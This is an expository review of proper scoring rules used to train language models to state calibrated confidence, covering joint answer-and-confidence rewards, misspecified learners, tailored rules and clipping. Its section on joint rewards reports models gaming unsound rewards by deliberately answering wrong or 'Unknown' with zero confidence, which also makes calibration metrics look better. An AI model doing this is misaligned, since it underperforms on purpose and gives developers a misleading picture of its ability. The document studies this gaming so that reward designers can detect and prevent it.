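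Repeated retraining avoids any such preference and leaves the result to chance. If the first model reports a probability below 0.6, later models move toward 0.1, and if it reports one above 0.6, they move toward 0.9. First reports of 0.55 and 0.65 could differ only by ordinary forecasting error, yet after enough rounds one bank would be fairly safe and the other would probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is still safer than a model that picks the fixed point to suit its own score, because no model is being rewarded for bringing about the harmful one. They suggest that people might use such a model only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, which requires knowing f well enough to check.

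McCarthy mentioned a similar difficulty with contractors in the letter to Shubik. He conjectured that if the result of a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to make the contractor work as hard as the owner would is to sell him the business. A forecaster whose report decides whether a bank survives is in much the same position, and a proper score gives the forecaster no stake in the bank.

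## Does the reward stay honest when the model also chooses the answer?

A model that answers a question and states its confidence has far more control over the event it is scored on than a newspaper has over a bank run it predicts, because the event is the model's own answer being right. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model that cannot guarantee a right answer can still earn the maximum by giving a nonsense answer, which is sure to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A strictly proper scoring rule does not prevent it, because the stated confidence is accurate.

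Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered HotpotQA questions well and trained its whole output with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Training only the confidence, as in Rewarding Doubt, avoids this collapse but does not improve the answers. To improve the answers too, the reward has to be higher for a right answer than for a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.

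### A test for joint rewards

Let R₁(r) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence r, and R₀(r) the reward for a wrong one. If the model's best answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports q honestly, it expects to earn

V(q) = q · R₁(q) + (1 − q) · R₀(q).

The model can always lower its chance of being right. If its best answer is 60% likely to be right, it can give that answer half the time, write gibberish the other half, and truthfully report 30%. Let V be the expected reward when the model truthfully reports its chance q of being right. If V falls anywhere as q rises, the model can raise its expected reward by making deliberate errors.

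Under a proper reward, the slope of V is simple. A small rise in q makes the reward for a right answer more likely and the reward for a wrong one less likely, which changes V at the rate R₁(q) − R₀(q). It also changes the report, but the honest report is already the best one, so moving it slightly has no first-order effect. This gives

V′(q) = R₁(q) − R₀(q).

A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Under a proper reward, the reward for a right answer, R₁, never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer, R₀, never rises. The gap R₁ − R₀ is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check the condition there.

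| Reward | V(q) | R₁ − R₀ at zero confidence | V(0.4) | Deliberate error pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + Brier | q² | 0 | 0.16 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 2q² − q | −1 | −0.08 | below q = 0.5 |
| Correctness + log | q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | −∞ | −0.27 | below q ≈ 0.65 |

Under all three rewards, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. For the two unsound rewards, V starts at 0, dips below it and then rises again. Because V is convex, the model does best either by trying its hardest or by deliberately answering wrong. A model that games such a reward would deliberately answer wrong on questions below the break-even point and answer the rest normally. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this if overall accuracy rises during training.

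The first row is RLCR's reward. Damani and colleagues prove a more general theorem about rewards that add a fixed bonus λ for a right answer to a proper score. Such a reward favors the answer most likely to be right if and only if, for every report r, the proper score for a wrong answer exceeds that for a right answer by at most λ. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2r, which is at most 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − r)/r), which grows without limit as r approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

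Tan and colleagues extend this to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. For smooth rewards, they prove that deliberate error never pays and honesty is always a best report exactly when three conditions hold:

- r · R₁′(r) + (1 − r) · R₀′(r) = 0 for every r between 0 and 1;
- R₁ never falls as r rises;
- R₁ is at least as large as R₀ as r approaches 0.

The first two conditions make the reward proper, and the third is the check at zero confidence. If R₁ also has a positive slope everywhere, only the honest probability maximizes the expected reward for a given answer, and an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

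A reward can pass this test and still give the model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Under RLCR, raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. OpenForecaster's bonus of 2 makes V equal to q + q², which adds 0.11 and 0.27, so it encourages progress on those questions more than RLCR does.

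### Gaming in trained models

Tan and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model in the RLCR experiments. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the spread of rewards, so the distortion from that division cannot explain the results. The four sets of questions were the original HotpotQA, a modified HotpotQA, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath. In the modified HotpotQA, which was similar to the one used in RLCR's training, easy questions kept both necessary paragraphs and hard questions lost both.

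When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy was at most 0.04% on every set. The table gives percent accuracy for the rewards that included correctness.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, all | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 42.4 | 32.3 | 65.7 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 |
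| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + log | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 64.7 |

As the theory predicts, the log combination, which has the higher break-even point, did more damage on the modified HotpotQA than the doubled Brier score. Both did proportionally more damage on hard questions. The log combination did damage even on easy questions, which makes sense because an honest model gets about 63% of them right, slightly below the break-even point of 65%. Late in training, some outputs gave "Unknown" as the answer, with a confidence of 0.

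Calibration measures would not have revealed the problem. On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with correctness plus the log score had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, while the model trained with the sound Brier combination had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.75. The model that games the reward looks better on both measures because it can easily predict failure on a question it does not try to answer.

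Gaming was theoretically possible in several runs, but little or none appeared. On the original HotpotQA, this may be because the model's reports under the doubled Brier score barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59), leaving it no good way to choose which questions to abandon. If every question seems about 65% likely to be answered correctly, answering them all is the better policy under that reward. The BigMath result is harder to explain. The model's average stated confidence on the hard questions was 46% under the same reward, which should have favored abandoning many of them, yet it answered them about as well as the model trained for correctness alone.

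The timing of accuracy gains during training could explain this. At the start, the model answered 25% of BigMath and 16% of DeepMath correctly, well below the break-even point on both. Training for correctness alone raised these figures to 67% and 42%. On BigMath, accuracy may have passed the break-even point before the model learned to give up, but on DeepMath it could not rise that high. The starting point mattered in a similar way in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on bluffing.

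The newer Qwen3-4B gamed the reward mainly on hard questions. On the modified HotpotQA, training with the log combination instead of for correctness alone lowered its accuracy from 21.3% to 10.5% on hard questions, but only from 66.6% to 62.8% on easy ones. It was trained for 200 steps instead of 500, so the milder effect may reflect less training. On DeepMath, it reached 79% accuracy under the same reward and showed no sign of gaming it.

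Damani and colleagues had earlier found that a model gamed a reward containing the log score on one task but not on another. In their toy task, the model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, predicts the next draw and states its confidence. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, a 7-billion-parameter model answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score in place of the log score, its accuracy was 34.4%. They saw no gaming when they trained the same model on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score. They suggest that whether the model games the reward depends on the data and the size of the model.

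That HotpotQA result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test questions in this comparison all included both necessary paragraphs, unlike many of the training questions. A model gaming the reward has the least reason to give up on such questions. More reassuringly, the model averaged 53.6% accuracy on six other sets of questions, about the same as the 53.9% of the model trained only for correctness.

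### From abstention to confidence

Giving up is sometimes reasonable, since a doctor may prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 40% chance of being right. But the unsound rewards set the threshold for giving up by accident. If the Brier score has a weight k above 1, the model earns more by giving up when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k, a number that the designer may never have worked out. The model also stops practicing on the questions it abandons.

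Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold openly. The instructions for a question tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint printed 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) Answering has an expected value of

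q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. Multiplying every payment by 1 − t leaves the best choice unchanged and gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains with this version and cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

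Averaging over thresholds turns this scheme into a reward for stated confidence. The model always answers and reports r. The program scores the answer at each threshold below r and treats the model as having abstained at each threshold above r. As with Gneiting and Raftery's weighted total over people's thresholds, the average is proper, and it is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The model also gains nothing by answering wrong on purpose. If it reports honestly, its expected reward at each threshold t is q − t when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and neither amount falls as q rises.

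With the rescaled payments and all thresholds weighted equally, a right answer earns r − r²/2 and a wrong one earns −r²/2. Doubling both gives RLCR's reward exactly. With the original payments, a right answer earns r and a wrong one earns r + ln(1 − r), which penalizes wrong answers given with near-100% confidence much more heavily. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every smooth reward that passes their test is a weighted average of this kind, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

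They also trained Qwen2.5-3B with the version based on the original payments. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on three sets of questions, but on DeepMath it was 26%, compared with 42%. This reward gave the model no incentive to err, but it had less to gain from trying to answer correctly. A 40% chance of success is worth 0.09 under this reward, 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under correctness alone. This may explain the lower accuracy on DeepMath, though unstable training could also have caused it.

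Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared stated thresholds with averaged ones, using Qwen3-4B and a set of mathematics problems. First they drew a random threshold for each problem, stated it in the prompt and applied Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to noise from sampling thresholds. The size of the penalties probably made it worse. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99, and the average penalty is infinite for thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1.

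They then had the model state its confidence and used the averaged reward, which is the same as RLCR's when the thresholds are weighted equally. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, accuracy was 39.5%, against 36.1% after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was also slightly higher on two easier competitions. The model thus kept trying to solve the problems, even on a test where it failed most of them. On BeyondAIME, a smoothed version of ECE also fell from 0.56 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smoothed ECE was 0.46, against 0.82 for the untrained model. But both models answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so the trained one was still badly overconfident.

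### How common gaming would be in larger models

The models in these experiments had between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be more prone to deliberate errors. A larger model may be better at recognizing which questions to abandon, but it also answers more questions correctly, so fewer fall below the break-even point. The evidence so far cannot show which effect is stronger, because the 3-, 4- and 7-billion-parameter models also differed in training and tests.

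An experiment could separate the two by training models of several sizes on the same questions, for the same length of time, with correctness plus k times the Brier score as the reward. The break-even point would be 0.2 for k = 1.25, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.75 for k = 4. Researchers would estimate the chance of answering each question correctly from a model of the same size trained only for correctness, and look for a sudden drop in accuracy below the break-even point. If the drop moved with k, the reward would be causing it. They would also have to check whether the model could still answer the abandoned questions when given a reason to, for instance after brief retraining for correctness alone. Counting answers like "Unknown" would not be enough, since a capable model could earn the same reward with a plausible wrong answer and a confidence of zero.

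## What do learners report when they cannot represent the true probabilities?

Even a learner that gives its best answer to every question may be unable to report the right probability for all of them. It may be unable to tell some cases apart, or its reports may be linked, so that correcting one makes another less accurate. If its only limitation is that it can't tell some cases apart, it makes the same reports under every strictly proper rule. Different rules can lead to different reports when the reports are linked, because the learner has to trade one error against another.

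Suppose half of all events have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. A learner that cannot tell the two groups apart must report the same probability for both. Under every strictly proper rule, the best report is the average, 0.255, because a fixed report's expected score is linear in the event's probability. The learner is also calibrated, because 25.5% of these events happen.

Now suppose that a learner can tell the groups apart, but its internal formula makes the report for the rarer events exactly half the report for the others. It has to report t for one group and t/2 for the other, and no value of t makes both right. Such a learner is misspecified, which means that its available reports do not include the true probabilities for all cases at once. Under the Brier score, it minimizes

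(t − 0.5)² + (t/2 − 0.01)²,

which gives t = 0.404, so it reports 0.404 and 0.202. Under the log score, the best t solves 2t² − 3.52t + 1.02 = 0, and the reports are about 0.366 and 0.183. Both rules make the learner understate the likelier events and overstate the rarer ones. The log score accepts a larger error on the likelier events in return for a smaller one on the rarer events.

### How a rule weighs different probabilities

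Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe each smooth proper rule by a weight function w, which gives the importance of accuracy at each probability. If the true probability is q, a small increase in the report r changes the expected penalty at the rate

w(r) · (r − q).

The weight is the second derivative of the convex function G, so it is constant for the Brier score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the log score.

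At the Brier optimum in the example, the report is 0.404 for the likelier events, which is 0.096 too low, and 0.202 for the rarer ones, which is 0.192 too high. These errors balance because the report for the rarer events, t/2, changes only half as fast as t. The log score weights the first error by about 4.2 and the second by about 6.2. The second error therefore outweighs the first, and t falls until the two balance again at 0.366.

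The same weights appear in Gneiting and Raftery's weighted total over people's thresholds for taking a precaution. For someone with threshold c, a wasted precaution costs c and a missed one costs 1 − c, if the damage is 1. Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule adds up these costs with weights w(c). (*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, a 2024 paper, gives an accessible proof.) For rules with a finite best score, up to constants, the penalty for a report r is

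Under a proper scoring rule with weight function w, the loss for reporting probability r is ∫ from r to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens, and ∫ from 0 to r of c w(c) dc if it does not.

In the example, most people would make the same decisions whichever rule trained the learner. People with thresholds between 0.183 and 0.202 are better off with the log score, because the Brier-trained learner's reports would lead them to take needless precautions against the rarer events. The Brier score is better for those with thresholds between 0.366 and 0.404, who would skip worthwhile precautions against the likelier events if they relied on the log-trained learner.

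Each learner also beats the other on the score it was trained to maximize, so the two scores rank them differently. The average Brier shortfall from the true probabilities is 0.0230 for the Brier-trained learner and 0.0240 for the log-trained learner. The average log-score shortfalls are 0.101 and 0.099, respectively. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that every suitable scoring rule ranks forecasters the same way if they all use correct models without estimation error and their information is nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. Without those conditions, the ranking generally depends on the rule. Language models trained on finite samples of questions are unlikely to meet them.

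### When a low penalty does give calibration

Some practitioners expect any model trained with a proper score to be calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, which says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes the log score. Logistic regression adds up a case's features with fixed weights and converts the total to a probability using an S-shaped curve.

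Their counterexample has one feature, x, which runs from −3 to 3. The event never happens when x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between. The S-shaped curve rises smoothly, so it cannot match these three levels. With the best fit under the log score, events reported at 75% happen half the time, and events reported at 85% always happen. Reporting 50% for every case would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored lower.

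Błasiok and colleagues found a condition that does guarantee calibration. Take a finished model and adjust its outputs with a simple curve, for instance one that turns every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.7 into 0.65. The curve sees only the report, not the case behind it. It must also be gentle, so that the adjustments to two reports differ by no more than the reports themselves do. Let the gap be the largest reduction in the average Brier penalty that any such curve can achieve. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

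(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The smooth calibration error is a variant of ECE that treats nearby reports similarly instead of sorting them into bins. If adjusting the reports along a gentle curve cannot lower the penalty by more than 0.0001, this error is at most 0.01. A model can therefore be calibrated even when its score is far from the best achievable, as long as simple adjustments would barely improve that score. A similar result holds for the log score, with the adjustment applied to the logarithm of the odds.

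The learner that reports 0.404 and 0.202 fails this test because a gentle curve could change these reports to 0.457 and 0.053, which would lower the average Brier penalty by about 0.021. The learner's formula does not allow that change. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and can give each group any probability, so a tree trained to a low penalty should be calibrated even if its groups are crude.

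A deep neural network is closer to the tree than to logistic regression, because a few extra layers can compute a simple adjustment curve. Błasiok and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea for an idealized training method that minimizes the Brier penalty plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If applying any gentle adjustment curve adds at most 1 to the model's complexity, the finished model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They also suggest that ordinary training would find such an easy improvement by itself, but they call this informal and speculative.

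Whether a network is calibrated depends on more than its size, including whether it is flexible enough to adjust its outputs and whether it memorizes its training examples. Small networks in the early 2000s were often well calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of about 2017 were not, and many later image and language models were again. Błasiok and colleagues attribute these changes to the amount of training data. The 2017 classifiers fitted small datasets so closely that their penalty on the training examples no longer reflected their penalty on new ones. Many language models are trained on most of their first-stage text only once, so their training and test penalties are nearly the same.

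This result helps interpret the poor calibration that remained in some of the reward experiments. After ConfTuner's training, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.42 on questions like those it had trained on. If the errors were all toward overconfidence, lowering every report by 0.42 would cut the average Brier penalty by at least 0.18. A network with 7 billion parameters can surely represent that simple change, so the training probably stopped far short of what the model could do. Poor calibration on unseen tasks has a different explanation, which is that the guarantee holds only for the mix of questions on which the penalty is low. A curve that corrects confidence on trivia may worsen calibration on commonsense questions.

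### Rewards that punish over- and underconfidence unequally

Tan and colleagues tested a range of rewards, partly because learners may have limited capacity and be difficult to train. All the rewards discussed here are strictly proper and give no incentive for deliberate mistakes, but they differ in how much they penalize a misreport.

One family, Overconfidence-k, weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(1 + kt), so low thresholds count more. If the true chance of being right is 0.5 and k is 4, reporting 0.3 instead of 0.5 loses about 1.4 times as much expected reward as reporting 0.7. The Underconfidence-k family has the mirror-image weights, 1/(1 + k(1 − t)). As k grows, it approaches the Brier-log hybrid, whose weights are proportional to 1/(1 − t). Under the hybrid, reporting 0.7 loses about 1.7 times as much as reporting 0.3. The Brier score lies between the two families and penalizes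 reports that are too high or too low by the same amount equally.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B (a small Google model) and measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence. Overconfidence tended to shrink as the reward moved from the Overconfidence to the Underconfidence end of the range. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training for correctness alone, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with the Brier reward or the hybrid. The exception to the trend was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a high rate of badly formatted outputs, which reduced accuracy and so distorted the comparison with confidence.

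The trend shows that models trained with different strictly proper rewards can end up with different biases, even when the ideal report is the same. But unequal penalties alone do not determine which way a limited learner errs. The table compares four rewards for the learner that has to report t and t/2.

| Reward | Weight on threshold t | Report (truth 0.5) | Report (truth 0.01) | Average report |
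|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(1 + 1000t) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Brier | constant | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The events happen 25.5% of the time on average, so here the "overconfidence" reward gives almost no average bias and the hybrid overstates the most, the reverse of the order in the trained models. Overconfidence-1000 puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and in this example the worst overstatement is at the low end.

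Slow training could explain at least part of the trend that Tan and colleagues report. At a report of 0.9, Overconfidence-1000 pushes an overconfident model downward only about a tenth as hard as the Brier reward does, although both rewards equal 1 for a right answer given with full confidence. A model that starts out overconfident may therefore need more training to lose that bias, in which case its final bias would reflect how long it trained rather than what it could represent.

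### Brier or log rewards, and coarse confidence scales

Direct comparisons of Brier and log rewards in language models show small differences when the reward has no other flaws. In Ye and colleagues' forecasting experiments without GRPO's division, training with the Brier score led to a Brier loss only 0.014 lower than training with the log score, even though measuring by Brier loss favors the Brier-trained model.

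Tan and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the Brier reward and a log reward in which they multiplied the log score by about 0.19 before adding it to the correctness reward. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B answered 62.7% of the easy questions correctly with the scaled log reward and 63.2% with the Brier reward, and 20.9% and 20.3% of the hard ones. On the hardest DeepMath problems, the scaled log reward did somewhat better, with 42.6% against 39.8%. The unscaled log score did much worse because it gave the model an incentive to answer wrong on purpose, so its results are not evidence about how the two rules affect a limited learner.

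A coarse confidence scale also limits what a model can report, and the choice of scoring rule slightly shifts the point at which the best report changes from one level to the next. The tokenized Brier score of Li and colleagues favors the nearest level, whether the scale has ten levels or uses percentages. For sound rewards in general, Tan and colleagues prove only that the best report is the nearest level above or below the true probability. Suppose a scale has three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.28. The Brier score favors 0.1, the nearer level, because it switches to 0.5 at 0.30. The log score switches at about 0.27, so it favors 0.5.

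Rounding a probability to the nearest whole percentage worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.000025. With ten evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, rounding worsens it by at most about 0.003. These losses are negligible compared with the calibration errors in the experiments. Words such as "high" and "low" lose more information, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain why their models separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with words than with numbers.

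### Whether the choice is a matter of taste

Different strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters in very different orders. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared real forecasts of world events from ten people who answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. One person came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. Older studies of human forecasters had found that the choice among strictly proper rules made little practical difference, and Merkle and Steyvers quote a 1970 conclusion that different rules rank forecasters in essentially the same order.

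With ten forecasters and 21 questions, a few very wrong forecasts can reorder the whole ranking, so 0.15 is a poor guide to the typical correlation. The example does show that the choice can change which forecaster looks best. When people act on the forecasts, the choice is more than a matter of taste, because the weights determine whose decisions count most.

The philosopher Levinstein uses the same kind of average over decisions to measure the practical value of a probability. A designer who knows how people will use a model's reports can therefore work backward from their thresholds to the reward. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring and use weights of the form

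w(t) = t^(α−1) · (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score. Large values concentrate the weight around α/(α + β).

Buja and colleagues illustrate tailoring with an artificial example from the statisticians Hand and Vinciotti. Each case is a point in a square, and its true probability depends only on its direction from one corner, so cases with equal probability lie on a ray from that corner. Logistic regression can draw only parallel lines of equal probability, so it can match one ray but not all of them. When Buja and colleagues fitted it with the log score, its 30% line missed the true one. When they used a score with weights concentrated around 0.3, the 30% line came out close to the true one.

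This failure is worse than that of the learner with reports t and t/2. That learner always gives the more likely events the higher number, so someone with a record of outcomes could relabel 0.404 as 0.5 and 0.202 as 0.01, and the choice of rule would no longer matter. On the spiral ramp, relabeling cannot undo the effect of the rule, because the rule changes which cases get the higher report.

Buja and colleagues also tried tailoring on a standard set of real diabetes records with 724 usable cases. They repeatedly split the data into training and test sets, and compared ordinary logistic regression with a version tailored to a threshold of 0.9. The tailored version's decisions had significantly lower loss at a threshold of 0.95, but its advantage was borderline at 0.9, and it did slightly worse at 0.5. Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to gain less than simple linear ones, which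 suggests only modest benefits for large language models.

Tailoring also has a drawback for training. Merkle and Steyvers point out that a rule that concentrates its weight around 0.25 gives practically equal scores to someone who always reports 0.85 and someone who always reports 0.5. The rule is still strictly proper, but a learner's score barely improves when it corrects such a large error. A model trained on it could be very inaccurate for any user whose threshold the designer did not foresee.

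### Serving users nobody has met

Public chatbots and forecasting services cannot know every user's threshold. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what a forecaster can guarantee without knowing these thresholds. They show that a forecaster can get a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the event's overall frequency and still leave some users worse off than the constant forecast would.

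In one example, an event happens half the time. A forecaster who always reports 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time in both directions has an average Brier penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. One user's stakes are equivalent to choosing whether to pay $1 for a precaution that prevents $10 of damage if the event happens. This user always takes the precaution under the constant forecast, at a cost of $1 per forecast. Under the better-scoring forecaster, the user takes it half the time but is unprotected when the event happens in a tenth of all cases, so the average cost is $0.50 for precautions plus $1.00 in damage, or $1.50 per forecast.

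Kleinberg and colleagues extend this to every bounded proper rule. For any such rule, a forecaster can do about as well as the benchmark while its loss under some other bounded rule, and hence for some user, keeps growing with the number of forecasts. The theorem does not cover the log score, which is unbounded. The log score would give the forecaster in the example minus infinity, the worst possible score, but this does not show how well it protects users in general.

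An alternative measure, the U-calibration error, is the largest extra loss that the forecasts incur under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with always forecasting the overall frequency. If it stays small, no user with bounded stakes does much worse by following the forecasts than by following that frequency. For yes-or-no events, checking each threshold separately is enough to estimate this error to within a factor of two.

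Good calibration guarantees a small U-calibration error, but a forecaster can be useful to everyone without being calibrated. For example, the learner that reports 0.404 and 0.202 is uncalibrated, but at every threshold its users do at least as well as they would with a constant forecast of 0.255, and those with thresholds between 0.202 and 0.404 do better.

Kleinberg and colleagues also give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over T forecasts grows only as fast as √T. No method can keep ordinary calibration error that low in the worst case. But U-calibration error is measured over a whole series of forecasts and takes the worst case over users, so it is better suited to checking a trained model than to rewarding a single report. It is also a weak standard, since a forecaster meets it by doing no worse than always forecasting the overall frequency. With several possible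 outcomes, good calibration on each outcome separately is not enough to protect every user.

### A comparison that could settle the choice

Researchers could test whether Brier, log or tailored rewards serve users better by training copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward, and plotting the average loss from following each copy's reports at every threshold. The plot would show where one reward helps and another harms, which a single Brier or log score cannot show. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) provides statistical tests for comparisons across such a range of rules, so researchers need not pick one threshold after seeing the results.

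The rewards would need to be similarly strong at the start, so that the effect of a weak training signal was not mistaken for a lasting bias. The researchers would use several random starting points and continue training well past the point where the reports stop changing. They would then fit a simple adjustment curve to each copy's reports on one set of new questions and apply it to another set. If the copies became equally useful after adjustment, the choice of reward would matter little to anyone able to adjust the reports. If each copy were still better around the thresholds that its reward weights most, there would be a real trade-off, and the designer would have to decide which users to favor.

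## What do clipping and attitudes to risk do to the best report?

A designer can choose a strictly proper score and still train on an improper one if the program alters the score before using it in training. Some alterations are harmless. If S is proper, so is a + b·S for any constant a and any positive constant b, because the same report maximizes the expected value of both. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rely on this when they multiply the reward by 5 on questions with several answers. The constant a may even differ between the outcomes "yes" and "no" if the event is given in advance.

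Other increasing transformations can make a proper rule improper, even though they keep scores in the same order. Taking the square root of the Brier penalty, so that −0.81 becomes −0.9, gives the negative absolute difference between report and outcome. Exponentiating the log score gives the linear rule. Under either rule, a reporter with a belief of 0.7 gets the highest expected score by reporting 1. The best report depends on how a gain in one outcome compares with a loss in the other, and these transformations change that comparison.

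### Limiting the score or limiting the report

The log score must be altered because a program cannot train on a reward of minus infinity. Score clipping sets a floor on the score at, say, −3. Report clipping moves the report into a range such as 0.05 to 0.95 and then scores the result. The worst possible score is about −3 in both cases, but the incentives differ. The table gives expected scores for a belief of 0.9.

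| Report | Log score | Score floored at −3 | Report limited to 0.05–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| 0.95 | −0.346 | −0.346 | −0.346 |
| 1 | −∞ | −0.300 | −0.346 |

With the floor, reporting 1 still earns the full score of 0 when the event happens but no longer brings the full penalty when it doesn't. Reporting 1 therefore becomes the best choice for every belief above about 0.87. Report clipping reduces both the reward and the penalty for reporting 1, because the program treats that report as 0.95 whether or not the event happens.

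Under report clipping, the honest report is always a best report, but it is the only one just when the reporter's belief lies inside the range. A reporter with a belief of 0.99, for example, gets the same score for reporting 0.95, 0.99 or 1, so clipping loses detail about near-certain events. On the graph of the convex function G, report clipping replaces each end of the curve with a straight tangent line. The curve stays convex, so the rule stays proper.

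Flooring the Brier score can do more damage than flooring the log score. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 is a common precaution in reinforcement learning. It would not affect RLCR, whose rewards already lie in that range, but AlphaBet's Brier reward sums the squared errors over every outcome and can fall to −2. Cutting it off at −1 would make 1 the best report on a yes-or-no event for every belief above one half. With a belief of 0.6, for example, the honest report would earn −0.48 on average, while a report of 1 would earn −0.40. Ye and colleagues keep the full range.

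### What the language-model experiments use

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe clipping the report, which means limiting the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking the logarithm. Their printed formula for wrong answers does not match this description, since at full confidence it would still take the logarithm of zero. They rightly call the change minor, and which kind of clipping they use hardly matters in practice, because the model can only report whole numbers from 0 to 10. It should switch from 9 to 10 when its belief reaches about 97.8%, whether the program limits the report at 0.999 or floors the score at the logarithm of 0.001.

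AlphaBet's main runs use the Brier score and need no clipping. For the log-score runs, Ye and colleagues use score clipping. If the reported probability of the outcome that occurs is below 0.001, it is scored as 0.001, so the lowest score is about −6.9. They prove that this makes the rule improper, using an outcome whose true probability is below 0.001. On a yes-or-no event, the incentive to exaggerate starts somewhat earlier, because reporting 1 has a higher expected score than honesty for every belief above about 0.9973. The gain is never more than about 0.001 per forecast, so the clipping probably did little harm. It also cannot explain why GRPO's normalization worsened the log-score forecasts, since the runs with and without normalization used the same clipping.

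Bereket and Leskovec avoided infinite penalties by letting the model report only probabilities from 1% to 99%. This has the same effect as report clipping, except that the model cannot write a number outside the range.

When a model also chooses its answer, clipping the reported confidence can remove the log score's incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 when the reward is correctness plus the log score divided by ln 202. Right and wrong answers earn the same reward at a confidence of 1/203, and the right answer earns more at any higher confidence. They trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford, Albert and Massengill published in 1966.

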